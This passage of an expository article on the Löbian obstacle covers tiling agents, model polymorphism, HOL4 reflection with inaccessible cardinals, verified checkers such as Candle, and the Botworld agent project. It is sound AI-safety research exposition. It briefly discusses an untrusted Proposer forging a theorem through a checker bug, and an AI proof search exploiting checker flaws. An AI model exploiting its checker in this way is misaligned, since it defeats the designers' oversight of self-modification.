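| Π2: for every x there is a y such that a checkable fact holds | Every leak gets repaired at some later time | Yes |
| Π3: for every x there is a y such that, for every z, a checkable fact holds | Every pump reaches a time after which it never fails | No |

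Their proof of the last row is by contradiction. Suppose such a series exists. Without its first theory, it is still a series of the same kind. The first theory proves that the second is reliable. The claim that each later theory proves the next one reliable is a true Π2 sentence, and a theory that is reliable on Π3 claims is consistent with every true Π2 sentence. So it is consistent that a series of this kind exists. A weak theory of arithmetic, together with the assumption "such a series exists", can prove all of this. The combined theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, and no such series exists.

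Łełyk and Walsh asked what happens if the series need not be computable. The answer depends on how the series is described in arithmetic, and under some descriptions endless series exist even for the stronger kinds of claim. An agent could not use these series, because its Checker must be able to work out the axioms of the next theory.

### Turning expected utility into a safety goal

The target theorem compares two expected utilities, which does not look like a claim that nothing bad ever happens. Fallenstein and Soares show how to give it that form. They replace the single value EU(o, a) with a value for each future step. EU(o, a, t), again between 0 and 1, is the utility received at step t, and a discount factor γₜ gives the weight of that step. The factors add up to a finite total c. The new target theorem is

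(9) Σ γₜ · EU(o, a, t) ≥ Σ γₜ · EU(o, fallback(o), t),

where both sums run over all future steps. They then replace the infinite sums with finite ones. For every pair of numbers h and k,

(10) [Σ γₜ · EU(o, a, t) up to step h] + [Σ γₜ after step h] ≥ [Σ γₜ · EU(o, fallback(o), t) up to step k].

The left side is the highest value action a could have, given its utilities up to step h, because it sets every later utility to the maximum of 1. The right side is the lowest value the fallback could have, given its utilities up to step k. If a is worse than the fallback, the left side falls below the right side after finitely many steps; otherwise it never does.

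For example, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, for a total of 1. The fallback earns 0.5 at every step and is worth 0.5. A new computer earns nothing while engineers install it and 0.9 at every step after that, which makes it worth 0.45. (The figures are illustrative.)

| Steps counted, starting from 0 | Most the new computer could be worth | Least the fallback could be worth |
|---|---|---|
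| Up to step 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Up to step 1 | 0.475 | 0.375 |
| Up to step 2 | 0.463 | 0.438 |
| Up to step 3 | 0.456 | 0.469 |

By step 3, simple arithmetic has refuted the claim that the new computer is at least as good. If the computer earned 1 at every step after the installation, the two options would be worth the same, and the limits would never cross.

Each instance of (10) is a finite calculation, as long as the utilities, the discount factors and their total c are rational numbers that a program can compute. The infinite sum of the discount factors after step h is c minus the sum of the factors up to h. So (10) is a safety goal, and provably equivalent to (9). An agent that uses S(n) can prove that if its successor proves a target theorem of this form in S(n+1), the theorem is true. Fallenstein and Soares state that a result like their original approval proof follows, but they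 do not write out the details.

After the rewriting, a definition of EU is no longer enough, because a program must be able to compute the utility at each step. The method also requires the target theorem to be "at least as good" rather than "strictly better". An action is strictly better only if the limits cross in its favour at some point, and a claim that something happens at some point is not a safety goal. A Gödel machine with Schmidhuber's original target theorem, which is of the "strictly better" kind, therefore could not use the method.

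### The button again

Within limits, Fallenstein's sequence allows safe rewrites without allowing endless delay. The parent can approve the more reliable computer, with the counter raised by one, if the target theorem has the form of (10). If the goal is for someone to press the button at some time, the argument for waiting relies on the successor's proof of a claim that is not a safety goal. The agent cannot use that argument, so it takes its fallback action and presses the button.

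Even a cleverer argument could not lead to endless delay. If the agent using S(0) waits because it has a valid proof that some later agent will press the button, then some later agent will press it, because S(0) proves only truths. The same holds for the series that Pakhomov and Walsh built for Π2 claims. Each theory in that series does prove the next one reliable on claims like "someone will press the button", so the argument for waiting might succeed many times. It cannot succeed every time, because the first agent's theorem would then be false, so at some step an agent must lack a valid proof and press the button.

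Discounting also makes the agent press the button, but it changes the goal. A deadline changes the goal too, for example to "Someone has pressed the button by step 1,000." A computation can check this claim, so the parent can accept the successor's proof of it. The agents may wait for a while, but at least one must press the button by the deadline.

If a successor's task is to get something done eventually, with no deadline or discount, Fallenstein's theories give the parent no such assurance. The parent can prove that the successor will never drain the basin, but a successor could also meet that goal by doing nothing.

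## One theory with a decreasing parameter: model polymorphism

In Fallenstein's sequence, a parent can approve a successor whose counter is one higher than its own, but not an exact copy of itself. Model polymorphism, another of Fallenstein's ideas, originally called parametric polymorphism, lets every agent in the chain use the same theory. Löb's theorem still requires something to decrease at each step, but here it is a number in the sentences the agents prove. MIRI's *New paper* describes how Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the idea in a theorem prover, partly to find engineering difficulties that the theory alone would not reveal.

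### An unspecified number

Take a theory such as PA and add a symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa) for a natural number, without any axiom that says which number it is. Then add the following axiom for each formula φ:

if κ > 0, then for every number n, □φ(n, κ) → φ(n, κ − 1).

The box means provability in the enlarged theory T, including its new axioms. This definition is circular, but the diagonal lemma makes it possible. The symbol κ inside the box is only part of the sentence that has a proof, while outside the box it stands for a number, which the axiom lowers by one.

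For example, suppose T proves that a program will leave a file alone for κ days. An agent that has the proof can conclude this, but an agent that knows only that a proof exists, and that κ > 0, can conclude that the program will leave the file alone for κ − 1 days.

Löb's theorem concerns the conditional □φ → φ, which has the same sentence on both sides. If φ does not mention κ, lowering κ changes nothing, so T proves "if κ > 0, then □φ → φ". When φ is ⊥, this statement means that T is consistent if κ > 0. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T therefore cannot prove κ > 0.

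Putting the condition inside the sentence does not avoid this. Let φ be "if κ > 0, then ψ", where ψ does not mention κ. T can conclude only "if κ > 1, then ψ" from the existence of a proof of φ. This condition is harder to meet than κ > 0, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

The designers can check that T is sound by trying one value of κ after another:

1. Let κ be 0. Every new axiom begins "if κ > 0", so it is trivially true. If the axioms of PA are true, then everything T proves is true when κ is 0.
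2. Let κ be 1. The new axioms now state that whatever T proves is true when κ is 0, which line 1 established. So everything T proves is also true when κ is 1.
3. The same reasoning works for 2, 3 and every later number.

Every theorem of T is therefore true whatever number κ stands for. If T proves that a program is safe for κ days, the designers can conclude that it is safe for any number of days. The agents cannot draw that conclusion from the proof's existence, because they would need to know that T is sound.

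In the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one participant says that an agent of this kind never discovers anything about κ. Another replies that this describes Fallenstein's original version, but that their own variant lets the agent prove κ > n for any n. The agent would have to get that information from outside T, since T would be inconsistent if it proved even κ > 0.

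### Counting updates

Fallenstein and Kumar apply the idea to the operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. This time an update may change the replacement mechanism, including the Checker, which the frozen-checker rule did not allow. They write Safe t v for "version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates". In more detail:

- Safe 0 v means that v does not overwrite the file while it is the running version.
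- Safe (t + 1) v means that v does not overwrite the file while it is running, and that every version v permits satisfies Safe t.

In terms of κ, the new rule allows the running version to install v only with a proof in T of Safe κ v. Let v₀ be the initial version, which follows this rule. The proof of Safe κ v₀ in T has two cases.

If κ is 0, the claim concerns only what v₀ itself does to the disk, so ordinary program verification is enough. If κ is above 0, we must also show that every version v₀ permits satisfies Safe (κ − 1). This holds because v₀ permits a version v only if T proves Safe κ v, and by the new axiom, the existence of that proof implies Safe (κ − 1) v.

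Losing one unit of κ does not matter, because one of the κ updates has already happened by the time v takes over. T therefore proves Safe κ v₀, which is the sentence v₀ requires for an update, so v₀ can install an exact copy of itself. The copy can use the same proof to install another copy, and so on without limit.

The method works only because the goal counts updates. Suppose the Checker instead required a proof of "no version ever overwrites the file", which does not mention κ. The parent could conclude from the existence of the successor's proofs that this statement holds if κ > 0. It could not draw any conclusion for κ = 0, so the Checker would reject the successor.

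The reservoir program's target theorem compares expected utilities, so κ would have to serve as a planning horizon, the number of future steps that count. If the Proposer had to prove that an action is at least as good as the fallback over those steps alone, the agent would reject any action that does worse than the fallback at first, because κ might be 0. It would turn down a new computer that earned nothing while being installed, however much it earned later. Inequality (10) from the previous section avoids this by assigning the action the highest possible utility at every step after step h. With κ in place of h, a short horizon makes the theorem easier to prove.

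But such a permissive test brings back the endless delay in the button example. If anything might happen beyond the horizon, somebody might still press the button after step κ, so waiting always passes the test and the button never gets pressed. Discounting prevents this but also changes the goal. The stricter rule requires a proof that somebody will press the button within κ more steps. The agent then presses it immediately, because no steps are left when κ is 0.

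### A copy of HOL inside HOL

One could add the κ axioms to a theorem prover's logic, but users would then have to trust them. Fallenstein and Kumar instead proved a similar principle as a theorem in HOL4 without changing its axioms. The theorem has an extra assumption about infinite sizes.

Every object in higher-order logic (HOL) has a type, such as "number", "truth value" or "list of numbers". Kumar and colleagues had already formally described HOL's sentences and proofs within HOL itself. Fallenstein and Kumar call the described logic inner HOL and the logic they work in outer HOL. Kumar and colleagues had also proved that everything provable in inner HOL is true in every model. A model here assigns a set to each type, and an element of a set to each constant, so that the axioms are true.

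This is not yet a reflection principle, because there might be no models. Even if an inner sentence is true in some model, its words could mean something else there. For example, the outer expression Suc x means "the number after x". Its inner counterpart is a piece of syntax made up of a constant named "Suc" and a variable named "x", and a model might interpret "Suc" differently.

Fallenstein and Kumar therefore build a model that gives the logic's symbols their intended meanings. A function called to_inner sends each outer object to an element of the model, and different objects of the same type go to different elements. The model interprets "Suc" as the operation that takes the element for each number to the element for the next.

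For each sentence a user supplies, their program produces what they call a certificate theorem. It states that the inner sentence has the same truth value in the model as the outer sentence has in fact. The program starts from the smallest parts of the sentence and works upwards, then goes through the definitions the sentence depends on and adjusts the model to fit them. The whole reflection principle follows in three steps:

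1. Suppose inner HOL proves the counterpart of φ.
2. By the earlier soundness result, that counterpart is true in every model, including this one.
3. By the certificate theorem, φ is true.

According to MIRI, HOL's polymorphism was the most important difficulty that the theory had not made obvious. A polymorphic definition covers many types at once. The definition of a list, for instance, covers lists of numbers, of truth values and of other lists. The model has to treat each of these cases separately, and there are infinitely many. Fallenstein and Kumar deal only with the finitely many cases that a given sentence uses. They also tag each element with its type, so that objects of different types are never the same element.

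The model's elements form a type, called μ, and the model cannot contain a copy of μ. The method therefore does not work for sentences that mention μ.

The automation is about 1,800 lines of code in the programming language ML, with about 1,000 lines of supporting proof. It is available in a public repository, *hol-reflection*, and needs the source code of CakeML, a project that includes a programming language with a verified implementation. MIRI chose the paper as one of five results to send to Open Philanthropy for outside review. Kumar and Fallenstein later found that the automation's running time grew faster than the number of definitions, which became a problem when they tried to use it to build an agent.

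### Strongly inaccessible cardinals

For the model to exist, μ must be large enough to contain all the sets that HOL's types need. Fallenstein and Kumar guarantee this by assuming that the size of μ is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. A cardinal is the size of a set, which may be infinite. A cardinal X is strongly inaccessible if it meets three conditions:

- **It is uncountable.** A set of size X has too many members to match them one by one with the natural numbers.
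- **It is a strong limit.** If a set is smaller than X, then the collection of all its subsets is also smaller than X.
- **It is regular.** A union of fewer than X sets, each smaller than X, is still smaller than X.

The size of the set of natural numbers meets the last two conditions. A finite set has only finitely many subsets, and a finite union of finite sets is finite, so these operations never produce an infinite set from finite ones. Similarly, they cannot reach a strongly inaccessible cardinal from smaller sets, even infinite ones.

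This property makes such a cardinal useful for building a model. If μ has strongly inaccessible size, it has exactly as many elements as it has subsets smaller than itself. One can therefore pair each element with one of these subsets and let the element stand for that subset. An element a then counts as a member of x if a belongs to the subset x stands for. Taking a union or the collection of all subsets never produces a set too large for μ to represent.

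The basic theorem is that if μ is strongly inaccessible and larger than HOL's basic infinite type, then □φ → φ. Fallenstein and Kumar can prove this for any φ that doesn't mention μ or other type variables, even a false one. For a false φ, the theorem implies that HOL does not prove φ. HOL cannot prove this on its own, but it can with the assumption about μ.

The basic theorem cannot be used twice in a row, because the outer proof assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, while the inner proof may use only HOL's ordinary axioms. So if an operating system used the theorem to approve an update, the updated system could not use it to approve the next one. Including the assumption in φ does not help. If φ mentions the same type μ, the automation would require μ to be smaller than itself. If φ mentions another type of strongly inaccessible size, the inner proof may assume one such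 cardinal, but the outer proof must then assume two.

### Cardinals in place of κ

Fallenstein and Kumar accept the extra cardinal and use a parameter t to count the cardinals they assume. They define LCA t as, roughly, the statement that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals of increasing size, the largest being the size of μ. LCA 0 is only the statement that HOL's basic infinite type fits inside μ. For each particular t, they can show that if HOL proves that LCA t implies φ, then LCA (t + 1) implies φ.

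That alone would give another finite chain, because each proof would have to name its level. They mention an earlier example in the theorem prover Nuprl, where each use of a reflection rule has a numbered level and may depend only on uses at lower levels. Model polymorphism makes the proof cover every level at once. The final theorem, for every version v, is:

If HOL proves "for every t, LCA t implies Safe t v", then for every t, LCA (t + 1) implies Safe t v.

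The variable t replaces κ. The first line uses as many cardinals as updates, and the second needs one more cardinal for the same number of updates. Fallenstein and Kumar's proof may build a slightly different model for each value of t, which is roughly where the name model polymorphism comes from.

The replacement mechanism requires a proof of the sentence quoted on the first line. The designers can prove the same sentence about v₀. For t = 0, they verify v₀'s own code. For t + 1, they may assume LCA (t + 1), and the theorem then shows that every version that v₀ permits satisfies Safe t. Together with the check of v₀'s own code, this proves Safe (t + 1) v₀. The theorem uses up one cardinal and the replacement uses up one update, so the two numbers match again.

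### Three replacements

As an illustration, suppose the designers believe LCA 3 and the operating system replaces itself three times. Version v₁ repairs a fault in the disk driver and leaves the Checker unchanged. Version v₂ has a new Checker that accepts shorter proofs. Version v₃ is a byte-for-byte copy of v₂ for a second computer.

**From v₀ to v₁.** The Proposer submits v₁ with a proof of "for every t, if LCA t, then Safe t v₁", and the Checker passes it. Since the designers believe LCA 3, the final theorem with t = 2 gives them Safe 2 v₁. So v₁ will leave the file alone while it runs, and any version it permits will satisfy Safe 1.

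**From v₁ to v₂.** The Proposer must prove the same sentence about v₂, which has a different Checker. The proof must therefore also show that whenever the new Checker accepts an update, a proof of the required sentence exists in HOL. This is a claim about code and proofs, like Milawa's fidelity claim, and Löb's theorem does not prevent HOL from proving it. The rest of the proof applies the final theorem inside HOL. Because v₁ permits v₂, Safe 2 v₁ gives the designers Safe 1 v₂.

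For the step from v₂ to v₃, the Proposer can resubmit the proof about v₂, since v₃ is the same program. The new Checker accepts it, and Safe 1 v₂ gives Safe 0 v₃. So v₃ will not overwrite the file while it runs.

| Running version | Cardinals still available | What the designers know |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | 3 | Safe for three updates |
| v₁ | 2 | Safe for two updates |
| v₂ | 1 | Safe for one update |
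| v₃ | 0 | Safe until the next update |

An agent that started with T(3) would now be using T(0), with no levels left. This has not happened to v₃, because the cardinals in the table are part of the designers' reasoning and no version stores a count of them. If the Proposer submits a fourth update with the usual proof, v₃ will install it. The designers' argument from LCA 3 does not cover that update, but if they also believe LCA 4, they can start the table one row higher without changing the software.

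### The assumption that remains

To know that the file is safe after any number of updates, the designers must believe LCA (t + 1) for every t. HOL cannot prove this if it is consistent, and neither can ZFC. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal is enough to construct a model of HOL in which the assumption holds. A Mahlo cardinal κ is strongly inaccessible and, among other properties, has κ strongly inaccessible cardinals below it. They call this a much stronger assumption, though not an uncommon one in set theory. One strongly inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many others below it would be enough.

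The file's protection depends on this assumption. Suppose HOL could prove that LCA 5 is false, and therefore that LCA t is false for every larger t. The sentence "for every t, if LCA t, then Safe t v" would then be trivially true from t = 5 onwards, and the Proposer would have to prove safety only for the first four updates. An update that scheduled the file's destruction for the fifth replacement would pass the Checker. Nobody has found such a refutation, and set theorists who work with these cardinals do not expect one.

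The need for so many cardinals comes more from the implementation than from the idea. If T is PA with κ and its axioms, the argument that sets κ to 0, then 1, then 2 needs only the soundness of PA, and no cardinals. If T starts from ZFC, the same argument works with one strongly inaccessible cardinal, and Fallenstein and Soares assume the same for every T(n) in the finite chain. The HOL4 version needs more because it proves its reflection principle by constructing models, and a model in which LCA t holds has to fit inside a larger one. Fallenstein and Kumar say that even their basic theorem assumes more than a model of HOL requires. They chose strongly inaccessible cardinals because set theorists have studied them and know what the assumption means.

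Fallenstein and Kumar write that outer HOL must always assume more than inner HOL, and they do not claim to have escaped Gödel's theorem. The parent proves "if LCA t, then Safe t v", and the designers supply that condition themselves. It never proves outright that its successor will be safe for every number of updates. A Checker that required the same conclusion without the condition would reject the successor, just as the reservoir program rejected its copy.

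So the obstacle moves to the designers' assumptions. This is still an improvement, because the earlier agents could not use what their designers believed. Here the designers can state one assumption at the start that covers every later replacement, including exact copies and versions with new Checkers. For rules such as "never overwrite the file", it is hard to see what else they could reasonably ask for when the theory stays the same.

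Model polymorphism lets agents keep the same theory forever, but it does not let them add even the axiom κ > 0, which the designers have good reason to accept. If a successor's Checker used T plus this axiom, its proofs would not cover the case κ = 0. When the parent lowered κ by one, it would have no guarantee for κ = 1, so it could not prove Safe κ for the successor. In 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein still listed model polymorphism as a partial solution and wrote that improvements to it "would be nice".

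## Attempts to build it: verified checkers and the Botworld agent

An agent based on model polymorphism needs a Checker with correct code and a reflection principle for the Checker's logic. Work on making checker code correct began before anyone applied it to self-rewriting systems, because mathematicians and engineers rely on theorem provers, which sometimes have bugs. Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, recalls an announcement that a prover had solved an open problem, but the supposed solution came from a bug in the prover.

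### Harrison's two consistency proofs

HOL Light is a theorem prover for higher-order logic (HOL). Its kernel is about 400 lines of OCaml code. The rest of the system, including user code, can obtain a theorem only by having the kernel carry out the steps. The kernel therefore does the job of a Checker, and everything else can be as unreliable as a Proposer.

Harrison set out to verify this kernel in HOL Light itself. HOL cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so he proved two nearby results:

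- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with one extra axiom proves that HOL is consistent.

The axiom of infinity states that one of HOL's basic types has infinitely many members. Without it, a one-element set can represent that type. Every type HOL builds from its basic types is then finite, and one infinite set can contain a model of them all. Ordinary HOL has infinite sets, so it can construct this model.

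With the axiom of infinity, the model has to include the natural numbers, the collection of all sets of natural numbers, the collection of all sets of those, and so on. Each collection is larger than the one before, and HOL cannot prove that any set is large enough to hold all of them. Harrison's extra axiom provides such a set. Its size is an uncountable strong limit but need not be regular, so the axiom is much weaker than one that requires a strongly inaccessible cardinal. Ordinary set theory proves that a set of this size exists.

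Harrison argues that the first result addresses most practical concerns, even though hardly anyone would want to do mathematics without infinite sets. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL provers have involved renaming variables, and such bugs lead to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. For example, a function might take a truth value x and ignore it, returning a different variable that is also named x but whose type is not yet fixed. If a user then sets that type to "truth value" and the kernel fails to rename one of the variables, the two become identical, and the function returns its input instead of ignoring it.

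The proof that the kernel handles such cases correctly is the same in both of Harrison's results, so someone who doubts the extra axiom can still accept what he proved about renaming. The axiom is needed only for trusting the full logic.

Harrison verified a detailed model of the kernel, not the OCaml program itself, and left out the rules for defining new constants and types. He also knew that OCaml let programs change a text string after creating it. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) explains that this makes it possible to edit a theorem so that it no longer states what the kernel proved. An untrusted Proposer running in the same program as the Checker could use this to turn a theorem about opening a valve into permission to drain the basin.

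### From the logic to machine code

In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions and produced a verified version of the kernel in CakeML. They put two assumptions into their theorems instead of adding an axiom to HOL: that some relation between objects behaves like set membership, and that at least one of the resulting sets is infinite.

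HOL can satisfy the assumption about membership with natural numbers. Let n belong to m if digit n of m in binary is 1, counting from 0 at the right. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so it represents the set {0, 2}. This relation obeys all the set-theoretic axioms that Kumar and colleagues need except infinity, since every number has only finitely many 1s. They point out that nobody can exhibit a relation in HOL that satisfies both assumptions, because doing so would prove HOL consistent. The strongly inaccessible cardinal in the reflection library fills this gap. According to MIRI, Kumar had already shown that a model of set theory in HOL yields a model of HOL in HOL, and Fallenstein and Kumar then derived the model of set theory from a simpler axiom.

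Kumar and colleagues call HOL's rules sound because anything the rules derive from statements that hold in every model also holds in every model. HOL can prove this without conflicting with Gödel's theorem, since this kind of soundness does not require a model to exist. To conclude that HOL is consistent, they must also assume that the infinite set exists.

*A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) describes how this work led to Candle, a full theorem prover modelled on HOL Light. Users type commands into Candle, which compiles them to machine code and runs them immediately. Users can make Candle print any text, including text that looks like a theorem, so the kernel has its own output channel. The main result is that everything the machine code prints on this channel follows from HOL's rules of inference.

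The result covers any code users load, because Candle first checks that the code does not interfere with the kernel's data. It therefore applies to situations like the agent's, where untrusted code runs next to a Checker. The only exception is that the program may stop early if it runs out of memory.

This theorem concerns only the Checker's code, so it needs no assumption about sets. Abrahamsson's thesis also contains a smaller program that checks recorded proofs. That program's main theorem covers both its machine code and the truth of the proved sentences. Only the part about truth needs an extra condition, "is_set_theory", which supplies the sets that give HOL's sentences their meaning.

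A parent lacks the same kind of assumption when it tries to approve a Checker that uses the parent's own theory, so the Löbian obstacle also appears in ordinary verification work aimed at removing bugs. It did not affect the proof of Milawa's soundness. Kumar and colleagues note that this proof needed no assumption about sets because Milawa's logic is weaker than HOL.

### What verification costs, and what it leaves unverified

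Abrahamsson's verified proof checker is not especially slow. It took 9.7 seconds on a file of about 1.7 million proof commands, while an existing unverified checker took 2.0 seconds with the fastest of three compilers and 85 seconds with the slowest.

In 2022 Candle could run most of the files that HOL Light loads at startup, but parts of HOL Light's library still needed adapting. *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025) describes the finished proof at length. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* provides the system for download and lists a second 2025 paper, on fast computation. Candle's developers had added a kernel function that calculates results directly instead of deriving them through many small steps, which made some proofs several orders of magnitude faster.

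To add this function, the developers had to extend the soundness proof in HOL4, the separate theorem prover in which they had verified the rest of Candle. Candle is a very well-verified Checker, but it has no procedure for approving a successor, so it did not approve this change to its own kernel. Abrahamsson contrasts Candle with Milawa on this point and knows of no prover of Candle's type that can replace its own checker.

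HOL4 remains unverified, which raises the question of what anyone gains by using it to verify a similar and somewhat simpler program. Kumar and colleagues reply that other provers can recheck the exported proofs, so nobody has to trust HOL4 in particular. Candle could also, in principle, check the proof of its own correctness. According to *Metamath Zero* (2019), the kernel could not do this at the time, because it supported HOL Light's version of the logic and could not handle much of what the CakeML compiler proof used. Even a successful check would not be conclusive, because a broken prover might miss a mistake in the proof that it works, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge.

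### Rocq and Lean

The same division appears in provers with very different logics. Rocq, which was called Coq until 2025, is based on a theory in which proofs are programs, and checking a proof means checking that a program has the right type. Abrahamsson describes a checker that Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote and proved correct in Coq. As of 2022, it covered a substantial part of Coq's logic, but not modules or one form of polymorphism. Sozeau's team also verified their own method of turning the checker into a runnable program, after finding faults in the standard one. That proof covers the translation into a simple theoretical language, but not the translation from there to OCaml.

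The team had to assume that every well-typed program in the logic eventually finishes. This assumption, known as strong normalisation, implies that the logic is consistent, so Rocq cannot prove it for its own full logic unless that logic is inconsistent.

Lean is at an earlier stage. In 2024 Mario Carneiro presented a version of Lean's kernel written in Lean, with a correctness proof that was still incomplete. In 2019 he had shown on paper that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when one adds, for each number n, the axiom that there are n strongly inaccessible cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar rely on a very similar assumption for their series of updates. A finished proof about Lean's kernel would rule out errors in the code, but people who use Lean would still have to accept an assumption of this kind.

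### The 2016 review

All these projects verify a checker from outside. Fallenstein and Kumar's HOL4 library addresses the remaining step, from "HOL proves φ" to φ. An anonymous expert who reviewed their paper for Open Philanthropy in 2016 called the results "an important milestone". As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had previously shown how to use a general-purpose theorem prover to reason about programs that check proofs about other such programs, nested to any chosen depth. The reviewer credited the paper with building the first concrete machinery and with seeing the connection to self-updating software, although using inaccessible cardinals for this purpose was not new.

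The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not verified a self-updating operating system, which the paper used as motivation. Without a case study, nobody could tell whether the method would work at scale, and it might fail in ways that were hard to predict. The library defined what an HOL proof is, but apparently did not include the program, written in HOL, that a self-updating system would need to check a particular proof.

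The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One of them could probably write the code in well under a year, though the design decisions were harder to predict. The reviewer recommended a follow-up project built around one specific piece of software, with a benefit that expert programmers could understand even if they had never used a theorem prover.

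### An agent in Botworld

Kumar and Fallenstein were already attempting a case study, though with a toy agent rather than ordinary software. They proposed to implement agents that had existed only as pen-and-paper proofs, partly to encourage the builders of theorem provers to support this kind of reasoning. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risks, had recommended a $36,750 grant for the project.

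The agent was to operate in Botworld, a simulated grid that changes step by step according to fixed rules. Robots on the grid can inspect, build, destroy and reprogram one another. A robot's program is part of the grid's state, so nothing shields an agent's code from events around it. Kumar and Fallenstein set out to build a robot that can rewrite itself into a provably safe robot of the same overall design. "Safe" could mean, for instance, that a certain other robot survives.

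At each step the robot has to produce an action and the program it will run next. In the version that Kumar and Fallenstein presented at a theorem-proving conference in 2017, it does so as follows:

```
(program, action) ← run fallback
(program′, action′, theorem) ← run Proposer(observation, program, action)
if theorem has the required form:
    write (program′, action′)
else:
    write (program, action)
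```

The required form is a comparison between two possible futures. To state it, Kumar and Fallenstein describe the world as a state with a hole in it, where the robot's output belongs. If h is this incomplete state and u measures how well things go from then on, the target theorem is

u(h(program′, action′)) ≥ u(h(program, action)).

Suppose a robot's task is to keep a second robot from being destroyed, and its fallback is to stay beside the second robot and keep running the same program. The Proposer might suggest moving one square away and switching to a program that reacts faster. The theorem must then show that this change is at least as good for the second robot as the fallback. Because the new program will also have a Checker and a Proposer, the proof runs into the Löbian obstacle. Kumar and Fallenstein planned to use model polymorphism to overcome this.

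In January 2017 they reported the following progress:

| Part | State |
|---|---|
| CakeML, with a verified compiler | Done |
| Automatic translation from HOL to CakeML | Done |
| Candle, to serve as the robot's theorem prover | In progress |
| Definition of Botworld in HOL4 | Done |
| Design of the Proposer and Checker | Done |
| Library for model polymorphism | In progress |
| Proof that the design is correct | Partial |

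### Why the agent was so hard to build

The Proposer is a program that the robot holds as data, and CakeML did not yet have a verified way to run such a program on request. Kumar and Fallenstein instead pasted the Proposer's code into the robot's main program in advance, so changing the Proposer means replacing the entire combined program.

The proofs were a larger problem. A target theorem is about what will happen in Botworld, so the robot's logic has to include definitions of Botworld, the utility function, and all the machinery of model polymorphism. The designers had many of these definitions in HOL4, but a proof that the robot can check must use copies of them in the robot's own logic.

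The reflection library then has to adjust its model of HOL to fit each definition. The time this takes grows faster than the number of definitions, so a world model with ten times as many definitions would take more than ten times as long.

Kumar and Fallenstein began an alternative library that adds definitions as axioms wherever possible. This saves time but is risky, because a mistaken axiom can make a consistent theory inconsistent, which a proper definition cannot do. Fallenstein and Kumar had left new axioms out of the original library because adding them is not sound in general.

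They still thought building the agent was possible, "but with more effort than anticipated". They estimated that it would take four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into CakeML and the other prerequisites. The grant would have paid about $9,200 for each of those four years. They therefore changed their stated aim from building the agent to finding out how far theorem-proving technology was from making that possible.

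Two years later, Creighton interviewed Kumar, by then at DeepMind, for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (2019). Kumar said that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had been a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and had a better idea of what a prototype agent would require, but had not produced one.

Work on Candle has since supplied two of the missing parts. Abrahamsson's checker for recorded proofs, published in 2020, is a function in HOL that reads a proof command by command, which is close to what the external reviewer had said was missing. Candle also uses a new CakeML instruction, Eval, which lets a running program compile and run code. A robot's main program could use Eval to run a Proposer without having the Proposer's code pasted in beforehand. As of 2022, however, code that users entered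 into Candle could not use Eval, because the instruction did not fit CakeML's type system. That would be awkward for a successor, which has to run its own Proposer.

### What AI-written proofs change

The estimate of four person-years assumed that people would write the proofs. In 2026 AI systems write long computer-checked proofs of difficult mathematics, so the work should take far less human labour. Proofs are also unusually safe to delegate, because the Checker's verdict does not depend on who wrote them. Amin argues that delegating them is becoming practical for programs that modify themselves, with language models proposing both the changes and the proofs.

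Proofs that are easier to produce help both the designers and the agent. The designers could use AI to finish the robot's correctness proof and write a faster reflection library. The agent could use a language model as its Proposer. In 2017 the Proposer was a placeholder for a future program good at finding proofs, and such programs now exist.

They also make it more important for the Checker's code to be correct. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug in HOL Light that nobody had ever noticed would happen to produce his consistency proof. This is reasonable when the author of a proof is trying to write a correct one, but less reassuring when an AI system tries millions of variations and keeps whatever the Checker accepts, since that process could find a bug without anyone intending it. Candle's theorem about its machine code is valuable here because it covers every input.

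AI-written proofs help less with getting the definitions right. A proof can show that the robot's copy of Botworld matches the original, but not that the original definition of "safe" is what the designers wanted. In 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein thought proofs about AI systems in general were premature because nobody could yet specify what the systems should do.

More labour cannot supply the missing assumption, because if HOL is consistent, no proof of its consistency exists in HOL. If an AI system submitted such a proof and Candle accepted it, the proof would show that HOL is inconsistent. An AI system might also persuade the designers that the large cardinals exist, but the Checker accepts only proofs.

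## Changing what counts as permission to act

If a Checker demands a proof of the target theorem, it is because its builders chose that rule, and they could choose another. Milawa's kernel already uses a different rule. It installs a new checker when given a proof of agreement, and it doesn't require a proof that the new checker's theorems are true. Nik Weaver asked more generally which theorems should permit an action. His simplest answer is that if φ permits an action, □φ should too.

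### Acting on an assistant's report

Suppose the reservoir program has an assistant like the one in Weaver's example, which reasons in T and displays each theorem it proves. When the assistant displays φ, the target theorem for opening a valve, the program can prove □φ. Under the old rule, the program would still have to check the proof itself. Under Weaver's rule, proving □φ is enough for it to open the valve.

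*Naturalistic trust among AIs* explains that the rule also works when the assistant has proved only a useful lemma. If the program itself can prove that the lemma implies φ, then it can prove that this implication has a proof. It can also prove that the lemma has a proof, so by distribution, T ⊢ □φ. The report does not have to come from another machine. Weaver describes a machine that has a short proof that φ has a proof, although the proof of φ is too long for it ever to write out.

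If T is sound, T proves □φ only when it also proves φ. Given unlimited time, a machine could therefore take any action under the old rule that it could take under the new one. But soundness matters more under the new rule, because the theory PA plus "PA proves a contradiction" proves □φ for every φ. A machine that used this theory would drain the basin if anyone suggested it.

### What the simple rule misses

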